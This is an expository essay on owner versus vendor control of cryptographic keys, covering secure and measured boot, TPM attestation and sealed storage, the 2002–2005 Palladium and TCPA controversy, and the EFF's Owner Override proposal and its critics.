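# Owner Control and Vendor Control of Keys, from Trusted Computing to Governed AI Accelerators

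## How keys decide what a computer runs and what it reports

Many computers check a cryptographic signature on software before they run it, and many can also send another party a signed report of the software they have started. Both functions depend on cryptographic keys. Whoever holds those keys controls part of what the machine does, and the buyer often does not hold them. Engineers, companies and civil-liberties groups have disagreed since the early 2000s about which keys a buyer should have. The dispute began with personal computers and now extends to AI accelerators, the specialised chips for training and running AI models, because such a chip could report on or restrict its owner under rules that someone else sets.

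### Signatures and the root of trust

A digital signature uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a program, the signer computes its hash, a short string of fixed length (256 bits with the common function SHA-256). Changing a single bit of the program produces a completely different hash. The signer then uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can recompute the hash and check whether the signature matches it, but producing a matching signature without the private key is infeasible.

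A private key that approves code is a signing key. The machine that checks the code needs only the matching public key, or a hash of it, which takes less space. Neither is secret, but the designer has to protect the stored value against replacement, because an attacker who swaps in their own key can sign code that the machine will accept. Some designers therefore put the key's hash in fuses, which are bits in the silicon that can be programmed only once.

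A valid signature shows that the holder of the signing key approved that exact code, but not that the code is safe. A signed program with a serious flaw keeps passing the check until someone revokes it, for example by adding its hash to a list of forbidden programs.

The code that carries out the check must itself be checked first by other code. This chain of checks starts with the hardware and the first instructions the machine executes, which nothing on the machine can check. This starting point is called the root of trust. The entry for *roots of trust* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, briefly defines it as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". The *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), a specification by the Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, for the security component found in most PCs, explains that these elements "must be trusted because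 misbehavior is not detectable". A buyer can learn how a manufacturer built the root and look for a certificate from a laboratory that evaluated it, but cannot confirm from the machine's behaviour that it works as described. Every design in this field therefore depends on trusting someone's claims about the hardware, usually the vendor's.

### Secure boot and measured boot

A computer starts in stages. A small program in read-only memory loads the firmware, the firmware loads the bootloader, and the bootloader loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. Each stage has full control of the machine until it hands over to the next, so it can check the next stage before running it.

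Secure boot can refuse to run a program that fails inspection. The program in read-only memory holds a public key and uses it to check the signature on the firmware. If the signature is valid, the firmware runs and checks the bootloader against its own list of accepted keys, and the bootloader does the same for the kernel. If a check fails, the machine stops or looks for another program that passes. The whole decision takes place on the machine, and no outside party needs to know about it.

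Measured boot has the same chain of stages but never blocks anything. Each stage computes a hash of the next, called a "measurement", sends it to a protected register, and then runs the next stage regardless of the hash. According to the Trusted Computing Group, a platform may enter any state, including an insecure one, but must report that state accurately, and an independent process then decides how to respond.

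The protected register belongs to the Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, which is either a separate chip on the motherboard or firmware that runs on the main processor in a special mode, isolated from the operating system. The TPM stores keys and measurements in memory that the rest of the computer can reach only through a fixed set of commands. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an overview for the body that standardises internet protocols, stress that another component has to measure the software and send the values to the TPM, so the record is only as reliable as the code that makes the first measurement.

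If the record contains only hashes, someone who checks it later needs a list of good hashes or bad ones. If it also shows who signed each program, they can decide which signers to accept without knowing every version of every program. The Trusted Computing Group notes that revocation often requires both hashes and signer identities, since an acceptable signer will sometimes have released a flawed module. Many machines run secure boot and measured boot together.

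### The PCR rule

The registers that hold the measurements are Platform Configuration Registers, or PCRs. Software cannot write a chosen value into one. Apart from a reset, the only operation that changes a PCR is "extend", which follows this rule:

new value = H(old value || measurement)

H is a hash function, and || means the TPM joins the two values end to end before hashing them. One register of fixed size can therefore accumulate any number of measurements, and its final value depends on all of them and on their order. The registers that record start-up return to their initial value only when the machine restarts.

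In a simplified example, every value is a two-digit number. A toy hash function H joins two of these numbers into a four-digit number and returns the remainder after division by 97. The register starts at 00. The measurements are 31 for the firmware, 58 for the bootloader and 12 for the kernel. On a second machine, someone has altered the bootloader, so its measurement is 59.

| Stage recorded | Original machine | Machine with altered bootloader |
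|---|---|---|
| Firmware | H(00 \|\| 31) = 31 | H(00 \|\| 31) = 31 |
| Bootloader | H(31 \|\| 58) = 54 | H(31 \|\| 59) = 55 |
| Kernel | H(54 \|\| 12) = 77 | H(55 \|\| 12) = 80 |

The final values differ even though the kernels are identical, because the change in the bootloader affects every later step. The order of the measurements also affects the result. If the original three measurements are recorded with the kernel before the bootloader, the final value is 82.

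The altered bootloader cannot erase its own measurement, because the firmware records it before the bootloader runs. It could try to hide the change by sending the TPM a false number in place of the kernel's true measurement. With the toy function, sending 09 works, since H(55 || 09) = 77, the final register value on an unaltered machine. With SHA-256, finding a number that restores the expected value would take an infeasible amount of computation. *Platform Configuration Registers*, a chapter of Arthur and Challener's handbook on the TPM, explains that nobody can remove a measurement because the calculation is a one-way hash. The altered bootloader can still misreport everything that starts after it, so a reader who finds one bad entry has to discount all the entries that follow.

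A final PCR value is hard to interpret alone because each combination of program versions produces a different one, so the machine also keeps a log of the individual measurements. The log needs no special protection because a reader can check it by repeating the extend calculation over its entries. If the result equals the PCR value, the log is complete and unaltered.

### Remote attestation and sealed storage

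A remote party can rely on a PCR value only if it knows the value came from a real TPM and is current. Remote attestation provides both assurances. The verifier, the party that wants the report, sends the machine a fresh random number. The TPM computes a single hash over the PCRs selected in the request and uses an attestation key to sign that hash together with the random number. The machine returns the signature, the PCR values and the log. The verifier checks the signature, confirms that the random number is the one it sent, recomputes the hash from the PCR values, replays the log, and compares its entries with the software it is willing to accept.

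Without the random number, a machine could save a report made while it was running approved software and resend it later. Birkholz and colleagues point out that even with the number, the signature shows only that the TPM signed after the number was generated. The measurements may date from the last start-up, and the machine's state can change a moment after the TPM signs.

Whoever controls the machine could defeat the scheme by writing a false report and having the TPM sign it, so the specification prevents this. Every report that a TPM generates from its own state begins with a reserved marker. An attestation key will sign a message from outside software only if the TPM has hashed the message and issued a ticket for it, and the TPM withholds the ticket if the message begins with the marker. An owner can create and use attestation keys but cannot read their private halves, which stay inside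 the TPM.

An owner could still generate a key in ordinary software and sign anything with it, but nobody would trust the signature because the key has no certificate. The manufacturer normally certifies an endorsement key, which identifies the individual TPM, and a certificate authority relies on that to certify the attestation key. According to the Trusted Computing Group, an endorsement key without a certificate from a trusted entity is no different from a key made in software. The vendor therefore holds another important key, separate from any that approves code, which it uses to certify that a TPM is genuine. These arrangements are still being developed. The Trusted Computing Group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026) announced support for attestation keys that use a signature algorithm designed to withstand quantum computers.

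Sealed storage applies the same measurements locally. A program asks the TPM to protect a secret, typically a decryption key, and names the PCR values under which the TPM may release it. If the registers hold those values later, the TPM releases the key. If they hold anything else, it does not. Schoen, in *Trusted Computing*, an explainer for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, gives the example of a private diary. A virus that copies the encrypted diary to another computer gains nothing, since the other computer cannot recover the key, and an intruder who replaces the diary program with a doctored one finds that the replacement cannot open the file. (Schoen lists sealed storage and remote attestation among the four features of Palladium, a Microsoft design, alongside isolated memory and protected input and output.)

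A hash distinguishes one program from another but, as Schoen notes, does not show whether either is good. Gentoo Wiki's *Trusted Platform Module*, a guide for Linux users, warns that the value of PCR 0, which covers the firmware, may change after a firmware update. An owner who sealed a disk key to the old value and then installed a legitimate update would be locked out just as an attacker would be, unless the owner had kept a recovery key or resealed the disk key.

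### Owner, user, vendor and verifier

Consider a laptop that a company buys for an employee. The company is the owner: it paid for the machine and holds the owner credentials, such as the password that protects the firmware settings. The employee is the user. The laptop maker, the chip maker and the seller of the operating system are vendors, and they matter here to the extent that they hold keys the machine obeys. The verifier is whoever receives an attestation and decides what to do about it. (Birkholz and colleagues split this last role into a verifier that appraises the report and a "relying party" that acts on the result. One organisation often does both.)

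A computer's owner and its user can want different things. Doctorow (2012) argues in *The Coming Civil War over General Purpose Computing* that giving every owner full control of their computers would still leave employees who work on their employers' machines subject to someone else's settings.

The verifier's interests can coincide with the owner's or conflict with them. When the laptop joins the office network, the company is both owner and verifier. It wants to admit only healthy machines that belong to it. A manufacturer's certificate does not show who owns a laptop, so the company also keeps a list of the keys of the laptops it bought. Because the attestation key is sealed into the laptop, an employee who installs forbidden software cannot fake a clean report. When the same laptop connects to a bank that demands an attestation, the bank is the verifier, and the same key prevents the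 company from deceiving the bank. Birkholz and colleagues write that in many cases neither the user nor the owner must be able to extract the keys, a requirement that covers both situations. In one of their examples, a device maker releases a machine-learning model to its customers' devices only after a successful attestation, so that the customers can run the model without seeing inside it.

### Three questions for every machine

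"Who controls this computer?" is too coarse a question for machines of this kind. Three narrower ones separate the powers involved:

1. Who may sign code that the machine will run?
2. Who may change the list of accepted signers?
3. Can the owner change what the machine reports about itself?

A party whose key is on a machine's list of accepted keys can approve software for it. The power to edit the list is greater, because whoever holds it can add their own key or remove a rival's. Adding a public key to the list is called key enrolment. Doctorow contrasts a machine whose owner chooses the signers with one that ships with a fixed list and starts only software signed by a key on it. Both use the same cryptography. If the list is stored in fuses, even the vendor may be unable to change it after the machine leaves the factory.

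The main question about reports is whether the owner can obtain a signed report of software that the machine is not running. An owner can nearly always affect a report honestly by installing different software, which produces different measurements, and can usually decline to send a report at all.

On the company's laptop, the vendor alone can control the firmware while the owner controls the operating system but cannot falsify the report. Suppose the firmware accepts updates only from the laptop maker, and nobody can change that. To decide which operating systems may start, the firmware uses an editable list of keys (on most PCs, the key databases of a standard named UEFI), to which the company has added its own key. The laptop therefore starts a modified kernel that the company's engineers have compiled and signed. During start-up, the bootloader measures the new kernel and the TPM extends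 a PCR with the result. The bank then asks for an attestation and compares the log with its list of accepted kernels, which does not include the company's. The bank will refuse the company if it sends the accurate report or sends nothing, but the company can go back to a kernel on the bank's list. Without a flaw in the TPM or a physical attack on the hardware, the company cannot produce a report that shows a listed kernel while the laptop is running the modified one.

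## Palladium and the TCPA, 2002 to 2005

In the early 2000s, three connected projects aimed to bring sealed storage and remote attestation to ordinary PCs. An industry consortium specified a security chip, Microsoft designed an addition to Windows that needed such a chip, and Intel planned the processor changes that Microsoft's design also required. Many critics attacked all three as a single scheme for controlling PC owners. Defenders replied that the critics had confused separate products and described features that did not exist. The published designs settle some, but not all, of this dispute.

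### Who proposed what

Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA) in October 1999. IBM was soon selling its own security chip, which Safford (2002), in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA*, describes as basically a smart card fixed to the motherboard. Other companies were working on similar parts and wanted a common standard. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security engineer and a vocal critic of the projects, writes in his widely read *Trusted Computing Frequently Asked Questions* (2002) that the alliance published its specification in 2000 and that IBM began selling ThinkPad laptops with a matching chip in May 2002. The Trusted Computing Group replaced the alliance in April 2003 and adopted its specifications.

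Microsoft's project became public in June 2002 under the code name Palladium. In January 2003 the company renamed it the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base, or NGSCB, but the old name remained common. Microsoft planned to include it in Longhorn, the successor to Windows XP. Intel announced LaGrande in September 2002. Schoen notes that LaGrande and a similar AMD project, Secure Execution Mode, offered hardware support for all of Palladium's main features.

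ThinkPads sold in 2002 had a TCPA chip but no part of Palladium, which the chips then on sale could not support. Microsoft (2003) explained in a technical FAQ that Palladium needed a new version of the Trusted Platform Module, TPM 1.2, as well as changes to the processor, chipset, USB and graphics hardware.

### Two sides of one PC

Palladium would have divided a PC into an ordinary side and a protected side. The ordinary side would run Windows and existing software, including any viruses. The protected side would run a small kernel called the nexus, which would manage small programs called agents. To use the protection, a software company would move the code that handled secrets into an agent and leave most of its program on the ordinary side.

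The design had four main features, which a banking program can illustrate:

- Memory curtaining uses the processor to stop every other program, even the operating system, from reading or changing the agent's memory.
- Secure input and output protects what the customer types on its way to the agent, and what the agent displays on its way to the screen. A keylogger in Windows captures nothing useful.
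- Sealed storage keeps the customer's login key for that agent, or for another that it names.
- Remote attestation covers the agent and the nexus, and the bank can demand it before sending account data.

Microsoft counted only the nexus and its supporting software as the trusted part of the system. An owner should therefore have been able to modify Windows without changing the attestation, which is not possible with a measured boot that records every stage up to the main kernel.

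Each chip held two permanent secrets, one for sealing data and one for signing attestations, and the manufacturer certified the signing key. Because that key would identify the machine, Microsoft proposed that each nexus generate fresh keys. Independent companies would certify that these keys belonged to a genuine Palladium machine without stating which one, but would still have been technically able to link the keys to the machine.

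This plan left the owner with considerable control. The owner could run software on the ordinary side without anyone else's signature, and chose which nexus could run, identifying it by its hash. Anyone could write a nexus, although patents covered much of the design and Microsoft had not announced its licence terms. The owner could also decline to attest, but could not obtain a signed report stating that software was running when it was not, except by physically attacking the chip. Microsoft did not try to defend against such attacks, and argued that anyone who extracted a chip's keys would compromise only that machine.

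### What the Electronic Frontier Foundation called misconceptions

The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed the projects as designed, but Schoen, in his report for the group, also rejected several popular objections to them. He said the most common misconception was that the new PCs could not run existing software. A manufacturer could build a PC that refused unapproved programs, but nothing in the published specifications required it. The security model depended on isolating programs from one another, which left no security reason to ban any of them.

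Schoen also found that the hardware was not specific to Windows. IBM researchers had released open-source software that let Linux use a TCPA chip. Neither Palladium nor TCPA inherently prevented anyone from using a particular operating system, program or file, or required a mechanism for spying on users.

Microsoft said that Palladium's nexus took no part in starting Windows, so it could not block an operating system, a driver or an ordinary program. It also said that existing music players would keep working and that Palladium had no function for finding or deleting unlicensed software. Microsoft was describing its own unfinished product, but its statements match the TCPA specifications that outsiders could read.

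Microsoft also corrected early press coverage suggesting that Palladium would stop spam and viruses. It wrote that Palladium would not do so by itself, because everything on the ordinary side, including viruses, would run as before.

### Anderson on lock-in and blacklists

Anderson published version 1.0 of his FAQ in 2002 and revised several of its technical claims in *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003). He called the security chip the "Fritz" chip, after Senator Fritz Hollings, who wanted a law making such technology compulsory in consumer electronics.

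| Claim in version 1.0 | Reply | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The chip takes charge at start-up and checks and runs each stage. | Safford: the chip runs no software and only answers requests. | The chip is passive and stores a hash of the machine's state. |
| The chip checks for approved hardware and revoked serial numbers. | Safford: neither the specification nor any product on sale includes this. | The nexus makes these checks. |
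| Others can detect and delete pirated software remotely. | Microsoft: Palladium has no mechanism for deleting or disabling files. | This applied to the first version; later mechanisms are "more subtle". |
| The owner cannot turn off the check for pirated software. | Safford: no list of revoked serial numbers exists. | Anderson drops the claim. |

The revised FAQ was still wrong on one of these points, or at least did not yet have evidence for it. Microsoft's description of the nexus, published a month earlier, includes no list of approved hardware and no check for revoked serial numbers. It also states that anyone could write a Palladium application without asking Microsoft.

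Anderson's main economic argument is that trusted computing could make it harder for customers to switch software. In 2003, a law firm moving from Microsoft Office to OpenOffice had to install the new software, train its staff and convert its files. Anderson imagines that the firm has also received protected documents from a thousand clients, sealed so that only Office can open them. It would then need every client's permission to convert those documents, so it would probably stay with Office, and Microsoft could raise the price. He cites economists who hold that a software company is worth roughly what it would cost all its customers to switch to competitors. On that theory, a company with a mature product can grow faster than its market only by making it harder for customers to leave.

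The published design supports the technical part of this argument. Sealed storage let a program restrict a file to itself or to programs it chose, and Microsoft acknowledged that an application could require a signed licence before it ran. Microsoft offered the reassurance that no application could stop another from running. That does not help the law firm, because OpenOffice would run but still be unable to open the documents. Schoen reached a similar conclusion about Samba, an open-source program that lets other systems stand in for Windows file servers. Its developers had worked out Microsoft's network protocol by studying it. If Microsoft's software required attestations, Samba would need more than a perfect copy of the protocol to work with it.

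Anderson had shown that the design made lock-in much easier, but his account of Microsoft's intentions was largely a forecast. In 2003 Microsoft had not decided which of its applications would use the nexus, and Anderson himself thought that competition authorities might prohibit the most blatant forms of lock-in.

Anderson's other major warning was about censorship. He expected media players and word processors to download blacklists and refuse to open any file listed. The first entries might be pirated songs or illegal images. Courts would then order the removal of documents in libel and copyright cases, and eventually governments would target political writing.

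### Lucky Green's revocation list

Lucky Green, who criticised the TCPA in a 2002 talk at the hacker conference Def Con, made the censorship argument with a specific example. As Schoen retells it, a program receives a "revocation list" of documents it may no longer display.

Neither project included such a list. The program's author would have to build it in from the start or add it through a forced upgrade. The owner of an ordinary PC could defeat the list by editing the program to skip the check, or by running the program in an emulator, which imitates a computer in software and lets the owner control all the data the program receives.

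Palladium would have blocked both methods. A publisher could require an attestation before it sent a document, so only the approved program would receive it. That program would seal the document's key to its own hash, so a copy without the check could not open the document. Keeping the PC offline might not work either, since the program's developer could make it stop opening files until it received a current list. Schoen said that Palladium did not contain this kind of remote control but would make it possible to enforce.

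Microsoft replied that Palladium had no mechanism for filtering content, and that no protected program could censor another without the user's permission. Both statements can be true and Green's example still works, because the owner agreed to install the censoring program and it acts only on its own files. The example does not apply to documents the owner holds in an unprotected format, and it matters little if people can easily get the same material elsewhere.

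Green's claims about the TCPA chip itself, also made in the talk, were much weaker. Safford lists several nonexistent functions that Green's diagram of the start-up process presented as part of the TCPA design, including an approved hardware list and a list of revoked serial numbers.

### Stallman's "treacherous computing"

Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, objected to the projects' purpose as well as their effects. In *Can You Trust Your Computer?* (2002), he argued that media and computer companies planned to make people's computers obey them instead of their owners. He proposed the name "treacherous computing" for trusted computing.

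He correctly described the basic technical idea, which was to put an encryption and signing device in the computer and keep its keys secret from the owner. He then predicted that programs would continually download rules about which documents people could read, and would lose functions if the owner blocked the downloads. As with Green's list, this would have happened only if software companies wrote their programs to behave this way.

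Stallman gives the example of a boss who emails an employee an order to shred audit documents. The employee can forward an ordinary email to a journalist, but if the company has sealed its email to its own computers, the journalist cannot read it. This is a fair reading of the technology, and vendors promoted the same ability to companies as a way to keep documents confidential.

Stallman also warned that people might be unable to install free operating systems, because "some versions" of the technology would require a company to authorise the system first. Neither Palladium nor the TCPA design required this. Microsoft expected a PC that ran both Linux and Windows to keep doing so. The real risk was that Microsoft's patents might prevent Linux from using the protected side. Safford raised this concern, although he rejected most of the other criticism.

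In a postscript, Stallman grants that supporters are often right about the beneficial uses, but he considers these minor and achievable without hardware that keeps secrets from its owner. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, by contrast, thought the hardware valuable and wanted to change only what the owner could make it attest to. In 2015 Stallman concluded that the TPMs in PCs were harmless, because the attempt to use them for copy protection had failed, but in 2022 he wrote that the newer TPM 2.0 had made the threat real. He pointed to Google's attestation service for Android phones, which already prevented some banking apps from running on modified versions of Android.

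### Safford's defence of the TCPA

David Safford worked at IBM Research and had tested a TCPA chip on his own computer under both Windows and Linux. Writing in a personal capacity, he defended only the TCPA, not Palladium or digital rights management (DRM), technology that restricts how people can use and copy files such as films and music. He considered DRM "stupid" because he thought it could never be effective and took away consumers' existing rights.

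Safford mainly argued that the TCPA chip is a general security tool. It keeps private keys and sealed data out of reach of viruses, and opponents of DRM could use it to protect their own files. He compared the case against the chip to governments' attempts to ban encryption because terrorists might use it.

He also thought the chip poorly suited to DRM, which has to withstand a hostile owner. Resistance to physical tampering was not a goal of the TCPA's security evaluation. IBM's version sat on a small removable board, and an owner could unplug it or disable it in the firmware settings.

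Some critics believed that the chip depended on certificates from a central authority. Safford answered that owners could generate keys, sign messages and seal data without any certificate. Owners needed a certificate only for attestation to someone else, which IBM's chips did not support. IBM had never recorded the chips' endorsement keys, because no customer had asked it to.

These points refute many claims about the hardware then on sale. A website could not check that an attestation came from a real IBM chip, so it could not have used one to exclude a customer's software. The points are weaker against warnings about how the projects would develop. In October 2002 Safford wrote that it was unclear whether Palladium would use the TCPA chip, and he criticised Anderson for saying that it would build on TCPA hardware. Nine months later Microsoft announced that it expected to use the next version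 of that chip. The design called for manufacturers to certify each chip's key.

### Whether attestation was voluntary

Some developers defended attestation by arguing that the owner could always refuse it. Schoen agreed that the owner could turn the TPM off entirely or refuse a particular request. Microsoft went further and claimed that Palladium would enforce only policies the user had approved.

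There is a good case for letting people bind themselves in this way, because a promise is worth more when the person who makes it cannot secretly break it. If a hospital can prove that its software will not copy a medical record, a patient may be willing to share the record with it. Microsoft argued more generally that the technology that protects a film can also protect personal, corporate and financial information on somebody else's computer. Anderson attributes a related example to Roger Needham, who ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Europe. Buyers of used cars benefit when sellers cannot alter the odometer.

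Schoen replied that the freedom to refuse would mean little if important services required attestation. Some banks in 2003 claimed to require Microsoft's Internet Explorer, but customers could set other browsers to identify themselves as Internet Explorer. Microsoft's MSN website briefly blocked competing browsers, but their users got in the same way. Routine attestation would prevent this, so customers would have to switch browser or lose the service. Anderson added that anyone who turned the chip off would lose the keys to their protected files, and predicted that by 2008 the consequences of doing so might be intolerable.

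The disagreement is therefore mostly about markets. If a customer can easily find another bank that doesn't ask for attestation, consent is meaningful and the arrangement may benefit both sides. If every bank asks for attestation, or if one company controls a service that people cannot do without, the right to refuse gives little protection. The developers' argument does not cover that case. Schoen proposed letting the owner change the report, which would also have removed the guarantee that the hospital's patient relies on.

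### How Palladium ended

Microsoft first demonstrated Palladium in May 2003 at WinHEC, its annual hardware conference, and gave developers a preview that October. By March 2004 the project still faced uncertain demand from customers, according to an analyst's report, *Appendix A, Next-Generation Secure Computing Base* (Cherry, 2004).

*News Bits* (2004), in the computer security newsletter Cipher, carried two contradictory stories from the next WinHEC, in May 2004. The trade publication CRN reported that Microsoft executives had confirmed the project's cancellation, and Microsoft denied it the same day. According to eWeek's *Microsoft* (2004), the product manager Mario Juarez insisted that Palladium was "alive and kicking" and that a first version would still ship in Longhorn. But the conference programme had only three sessions specifically about Palladium, after giving it top billing a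 year earlier.

Juarez confirmed a redesign. He said companies and software makers did not want to rewrite their programs to use the technology (Evers, 2004, *WinHEC*). The original design gave strong protection to very small amounts of data, and only to applications rebuilt around an agent. "We set a pretty high bar for entry," Juarez said in an interview (Fisher, 2004, *Microsoft Modifying Palladium*). At the end of the month, Cherry (2004), in *NGSCB*, observed that Microsoft had never fully developed the original design and had revealed little about its replacement.

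The project resurfaced in April 2005, when BetaNews' *Longhorn to Feature Next-Gen Security* reported that it would appear in a preview of Longhorn later that month. The article again mentioned the industry's reluctance to rewrite applications. By then Microsoft had reduced its plans so that it could release the delayed operating system, which it named Windows Vista. Vista shipped without the nexus and its agents.

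The reports from 2004 attribute the redesign to the work that Palladium demanded of software makers and customers, and do not credit the protests. In 2008, however, Peter Biddle, the project's technical director, named negative perception as the largest factor in its end. He knew the project from the inside, and a company has reason to prefer an engineering explanation while it is still trying to sell the product. But he was speaking four years later, and bad publicity does not prove that the campaign succeeded. The burden of rewriting software is well documented as the reason for the redesign, but it is uncertain how much the criticism contributed to the later cuts.

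The part that reached Vista was disk encryption, first called Secure Startup and then BitLocker. On a PC with a suitable TPM, BitLocker can seal the disk's key to the measurements of the firmware and start-up files, so a thief who starts a stolen laptop with another operating system cannot read the disk. This use of sealed storage protects the owner's data without requiring the owner to send an attestation to anyone.

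## The Owner Override proposal and its critics

While Microsoft was still developing Palladium, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) proposed that PCs keep remote attestation but let their owners decide what it reported. Seth Schoen, the foundation's staff technologist, called the idea Owner Override. The designs of the time let owners refuse to send a report but not falsify one, and Schoen wanted owners to be able to do both.

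### How the proposal developed

In October 2002, EFF met people from the TCPA and from Intel's LaGrande project. The industry side asked how to redesign trusted computing so that it mainly let people trust their own computers, rather than letting Microsoft or Hollywood trust other people's computers. Schoen's first answer, which appeared in Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy*, was to let owners override a program's policies on stored files, for example by reading data that the program had sealed. A variant, "owner-directed migration", would have let the owner move protected files to another computer regardless of the rules their creator had attached.

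To keep malware from using such an override, Schoen relied on the hardware's ability to distinguish a physical action at the machine, such as pressing a button, from an instruction sent by software. Both the TCPA and Palladium designs already required this ability and reserved some operations for a person who was physically present. Schoen saw no reason why overriding a policy could not be one of those operations.

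Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, liked the idea but pointed out on his blog, Freedom to Tinker, that physical presence is not enough, because people other than the owner often get physical access to a machine. In his October 2003 report for EFF, Schoen also required the user to provide owner credentials, which stops a thief at the keyboard who lacks the password. The button press still blocks malware that has stolen the password.

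The 2003 report also moved the override from stored files to attestation. *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, which Schoen published in Linux Journal that December, gave the most exact description. It said that an owner who is physically present should be able to make the TPM generate an attestation "as if" the PCRs contained values of the owner's choice. Schoen left the commands and the user interface to a committee of the Trusted Computing Group.

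Suppose a bank asks for an attestation and sends a random number. The owner enters the credentials, presses the button and supplies the PCR values of a standard PC. The TPM signs those values together with the random number, using its ordinary attestation key. The owner also sends a log that matches the chosen values, which can be written without the TPM. The bank's checks all succeed, and nothing in the signature shows that the owner intervened. The real PCRs do not change, so the owner can still read them, and sealed storage still depends on them.

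### What a report would mean

An ordinary attestation shows whether the software on a machine has changed. Schoen argued that with the override, it would show whether the software had changed without the owner's knowledge. An owner who installed a different kernel could hide having done so, but a virus that altered the bootloader would still change the measurements and could not hide the change.

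In a hypothetical example, a bank checks 1,000 customers' PCs. Malware has altered 20 of them, owners have deliberately altered another 80, and the remaining 900 are unchanged. All 80 owners use the override, and the bank knows which TPM belongs to which customer.

| What the bank receives | Without the override | With the override |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of standard software | 900 | 980 |
| Reports of changed software | 100 | 20 |
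| Infected PCs among the changed reports | 20 | 20 |
| Owner-altered PCs among the changed reports | 80 | 0 |

The bank finds every infected PC with or without the override. Without it, only one in five flagged PCs is infected, and blocking them all would turn away 80 customers who changed their software on purpose. With the override, every flagged PC is infected. A film distributor checking the same PCs for modified players would want to find those 80 customers' PCs, but the override would hide them all.

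The result is less favourable if the groups overlap. Suppose malware later infects four of the 80 PCs whose owners use the override. Those owners don't know about the infection and keep supplying the standard values, so the bank doesn't detect it either. To catch it, the owners would have to check the real PCR values each time before overriding them. Anyone who overrides a report therefore becomes responsible for detecting malware on that PC, a disadvantage that Schoen left out of his table of pros and cons.

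A company would keep control over its employees because only the company would hold the owner credentials. If one company owned the 1,000 PCs and its employees had altered the 80, the company would see all 100 changes. It could still keep PCs with forbidden software off its network. The company itself, however, could use the override to deceive a bank or a business partner.

### What EFF was willing to lose

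Schoen conceded that the override would rule out some new applications. Online games send each player's PC information that the player is not supposed to see, and a cheater can modify the game to display it. Ordinary attestation could let the game's server refuse modified copies, but a cheater could use the override to report that a modified copy was official.

Volunteer computing projects such as SETI@home, which divided the analysis of radio-telescope data among volunteers' PCs, would lose a similar protection. Attestation could show such a project that a stranger's PC was running the real program and returning honest results, and could let the project send that PC confidential data. Neither works if the stranger can falsify the attestation. Schoen also listed the loss of "paternalist" policies, which protect people from their own mistakes, and of any benefit that owners might get from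 strictly enforced DRM.

The override could also weaken privacy tools. In the cryptography mailing list discussion *example: secure computing kernel needed*, Arbaugh (2003) gave the example of an anonymous file-sharing network whose members want to exclude a client that the music industry has modified to identify them. The industry would own the PCs that ran its client, so it could use the override to join the network.

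Schoen answered that the PCs of 2003 could not provide any of these guarantees, so buyers would lose nothing they already had. *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003), an anonymous post on the blog Unlimited Freedom, rejected this comparison. It argued that better data protection might make new services profitable, and that any services the override prevented should count against it. The point is sound, but neither writer estimated how many such services there would be or how much people would value them.

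### Whether the override makes attestation useless

The same blogger's more basic objection was that letting owners falsify attestations is like "fixing" cryptographic certificates by letting anyone forge them, and that it would be simpler to remove attestation altogether.

Wagner (2003), a cryptographer at Berkeley, distinguished owner-directed attestation, in which owners check machines for their own purposes, from third-party-directed attestation, in which someone else checks a machine and does not trust its owner. A system administrator who wants to know that the company's servers are running the right software needs only the owner-directed kind. The administrator has no reason to falsify the reports, and an intruder who breaks in over the network cannot falsify them. In this case, attestation with the override is useful, and the comparison with forged certificates fails.

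It is harder to defend the override when the verifier is a separate organisation, even one that the owner trusts. Schoen (2003), in *Difference between TCPA-Hardware and a smart card*, described an attack that worried him. A customer and a bank both want to be sure that the customer's PC is clean. An attacker has already infected the PC and also owns a second PC with its own genuine TPM. The attack has five steps:

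1. The infected PC connects to the attacker's PC instead of the bank, and the attacker connects to the bank in the customer's name.
2. The bank sends a random number and asks for an attestation. The attacker forwards the request to the customer's PC.
3. The customer's TPM signs an honest report that reveals the infection. The attacker throws it away.
4. The attacker uses the override on the second PC, whose TPM signs a report showing the clean software the customer used to have.
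5. The bank accepts the report and encrypts a session key for the attacker's TPM. The attacker can now read and alter everything that passes between the customer and the bank.

Without the override, the attacker's TPM would have reported the interception software, and the bank would have refused the connection. With the override, a manufacturer's certificate shows only that a genuine TPM signed the report, whose contents the TPM's owner may have chosen. In the example of the 1,000 PCs, attackers could make all 20 infected machines look clean to the bank.

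The attack fails if the bank already knows which TPM belongs to the customer, because the attacker cannot sign with that TPM's key. The bank would have to learn the key through a separate channel, perhaps by recording it when the customer visited a branch. A company can do this easily for the PCs it buys. Schoen thought the extra work was justified if it meant that nobody could use TPMs against their owners, but admitted that it might make attestation less useful for some purposes.

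The blogger's objection therefore holds when the verifier distrusts the owner, as EFF intended, but also when the verifier accepts any certified TPM, which EFF did not intend. It fails when the verifier trusts the owner and knows the owner's TPM. These cases do not cover a shared computer, whose users may have no common owner to trust. Jerrold Leichter raised this problem in an exchange that Wagner (2004) quotes.

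EFF later took up the suggestion to do without attestation. *EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles 0.95* (Schoen, 2004) offered the industry several options, including a TPM with sealed storage only. An owner would start a PC from trusted media, create a secret and seal it to that configuration. The owner could later check that the configuration was the same by having the PC prove that it had the secret, which it could unseal only in that configuration. The proof would mean something only to the owner or to someone who trusted the owner, because nobody else would know which configuration the secret stood for.

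### Lock-in through sealed storage

The blogger also accused EFF of inconsistency. EFF approved of sealed storage and blamed attestation for lock-in, but sealed storage is what lets a word processor encrypt documents so that no other program can open them.

Schoen had acknowledged in his report that sealed storage could make lock-in worse, but he considered attestation more important because a publisher needs it before sending out a file. That reasoning works for films and other material that comes from outside, but not for documents that people write themselves. The word processor is already on the PC and can seal each document as it saves it, without attestation. Schoen's 2002 version would have let the owner open those documents, but the 2003 version changes only the attestation reports, so the blogger was right on this point.

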